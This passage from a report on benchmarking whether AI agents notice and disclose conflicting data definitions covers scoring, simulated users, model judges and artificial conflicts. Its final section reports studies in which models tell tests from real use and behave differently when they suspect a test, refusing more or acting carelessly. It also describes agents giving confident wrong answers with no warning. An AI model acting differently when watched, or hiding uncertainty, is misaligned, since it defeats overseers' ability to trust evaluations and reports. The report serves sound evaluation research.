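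- Escalate is the share of wrong answers to conflict tasks in which the final message admitted some uncertainty.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, shows why the scores need to be separate. On 116 difficult web-search questions where the model started with a confident but wrong belief, it answered 55% correctly and scored 90 out of 100 on Identify. Its Escalate score was 0 because none of its roughly 52 wrong answers came with a warning. A much weaker agent built on an eight-billion-parameter model got 8% right but admitted uncertainty in 41% of its wrong answers.

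The scores can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers added a short instruction to consider other readings and name unresolved conflicts, GPT-5's Escalate score on another set of questions rose from 1.6 to 60.7, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. A developer who measured only one score would have misjudged the instruction as a clear success or a clear failure.

Two of the measures need changing for definitions. Solve rewards further searching, but searching can't settle an open conflict, so recording which definition the agent used is more informative. Escalate counts only wrong answers, so it misses cases where the agent guessed the right definition without mentioning the conflict. A test of disclosure should count every open conflict, because the manager needs to know about the rival definition even when the agent guesses correctly. Ask-F1, from HiL-Bench, scores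 only the agent's questions, so it would give no credit for noticing a conflict and correctly applying a rule to it.

The best template for the disclosure score is *EnterpriseRAG*, a benchmark from China Mobile (Miao, Sun and colleagues, August 2026). It has 983 test items built from 491 real questions that people had put to company systems, and 309 of the items include documents that contradict each other. An answer gets credit for recognising a conflict only if it states that the documents disagree and describes what each one contains. It gets no credit for picking one side, blending the two, inventing an explanation that reconciles them or just calling the information insufficient.

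Under this standard, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 13 models, at 44.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9% and GPT-4.1 18.5%. All 13 did better on items whose instructions included rules for handling evidence, such as citing both sides of a disagreement. The researchers didn't assign those rules at random, so other differences between the items may explain part of the gain. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

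The benchmark measures recognition only on items that contain a conflict, so a model that reported a conflict in every item could score highly. Its scoring instructions also include a questionable example. A memo gives one date for a conference, and the company's website announces that the conference has moved to the next day. This looks more like an outdated document than an open conflict, and many readers would be satisfied with just the new date. The no-conflict and settled versions guard against both problems.

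### Simulated users who help too much

Running 800 tasks with real managers would be impractical, so a language model will usually play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how much this changes the results. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then had 31 models do the same. The customer-service agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers supplied names, order numbers and dates that real people left out, and were less likely to push back when something went wrong.

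The simulated manager should use the ambiguous term without explaining it. If the manager writes "email the inactive customers, the ones who haven't bought anything lately", the agent no longer has a conflict to notice. The manager should explain the term only when the agent asks a relevant question, as the simulated user in Sullutrone and colleagues' benchmark does. A few simulated managers should reply that they don't know, because some real managers won't know either.

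Asking a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a description of how real customers behave, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. Developers should also use the same simulated user for every agent they compare. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

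### Judges that misread the log

How far a developer can trust a model as judge depends on what the model has to decide. Miao and colleagues compared their judge with human experts using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For conflict recognition, kappa was 0.93. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, it was only 0.41 for Identify and 0.43 for Escalate, probably because deciding whether an agent "recognised" something during a long search takes more judgment than checking whether an answer describes both sides of a contradiction. The human annotators also agreed with one another on only 76% of the Identify labels.

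Adding more model judges doesn't guarantee correct labels. GPT-5 agreed with each of two other models on at least 86% of the Identify labels, but it matched the majority of human annotators on only 70%. The gap is uncertain because the human check covered only 50 items, but it suggests that models can make the same mistakes. A developer should ask the judge narrow questions, such as "Does the message state that the data dictionary counts logins?", and have people check a sample of the answers.

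A program can also grade an agent wrongly. In the customer-service tasks, a program marked each conversation by whether the final database matched the expected one exactly. According to the people who had played the customers, 71% of the conversations it failed were successful, and 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Exact matching would also fail an agent that rightly left out customers who had opted out of marketing, because its mailing list would match neither definition. The program should therefore check the customers whose status depends on the definition, not the whole list.

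### Artificial conflicts

Real conflicts are scarce in test data. Only 27 of the 309 conflicts in *EnterpriseRAG* occurred naturally, and a model created the rest by altering facts such as dates and numbers. On average, the 13 models tested recognised 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the artificial ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that artificial conflicts are not too easy to spot, because with only 27 natural cases, the margin of error for a single model's score on them is about 18 points either way. The documents also supported more of the claims in the models' answers when the conflict was natural (83%) than when it was artificial (68%).

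Altered dates and numbers are also simpler than rival definitions, which may share no words. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, a keyword program that looked for openly opposed statements found only 18% of the conflicts. A firm that wants real examples for its test will probably need people who know the business to find them. Those people can also confirm that a conflict is unresolved, because a forgotten policy document may already settle it.

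### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test records and records of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best. The researchers left open whether models act on this ability unprompted.

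Some evidence suggests that they do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked that they were being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked that it was being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

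An agent that suspects a test might ask more questions than usual because two contradictory definitions side by side look planted, or it might send the emails freely because it believes no customer will receive them. Comparing the matched versions can detect some of these changes. If the agent becomes more cautious in general, its scores will show needless questions in the no-conflict version too. But if the conflict itself makes the agent suspect a test, the comparison won't reveal the extra caution.

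The firm can make its test harder to recognise by using copies of its own files and the wording of past requests. It can also mix records of the test with records of ordinary work and ask the model to tell them apart. If the model can do this easily, the firm should put more weight on how often the agent asks about or discloses conflicts in its real work, which people can check by reviewing a sample of the logs.
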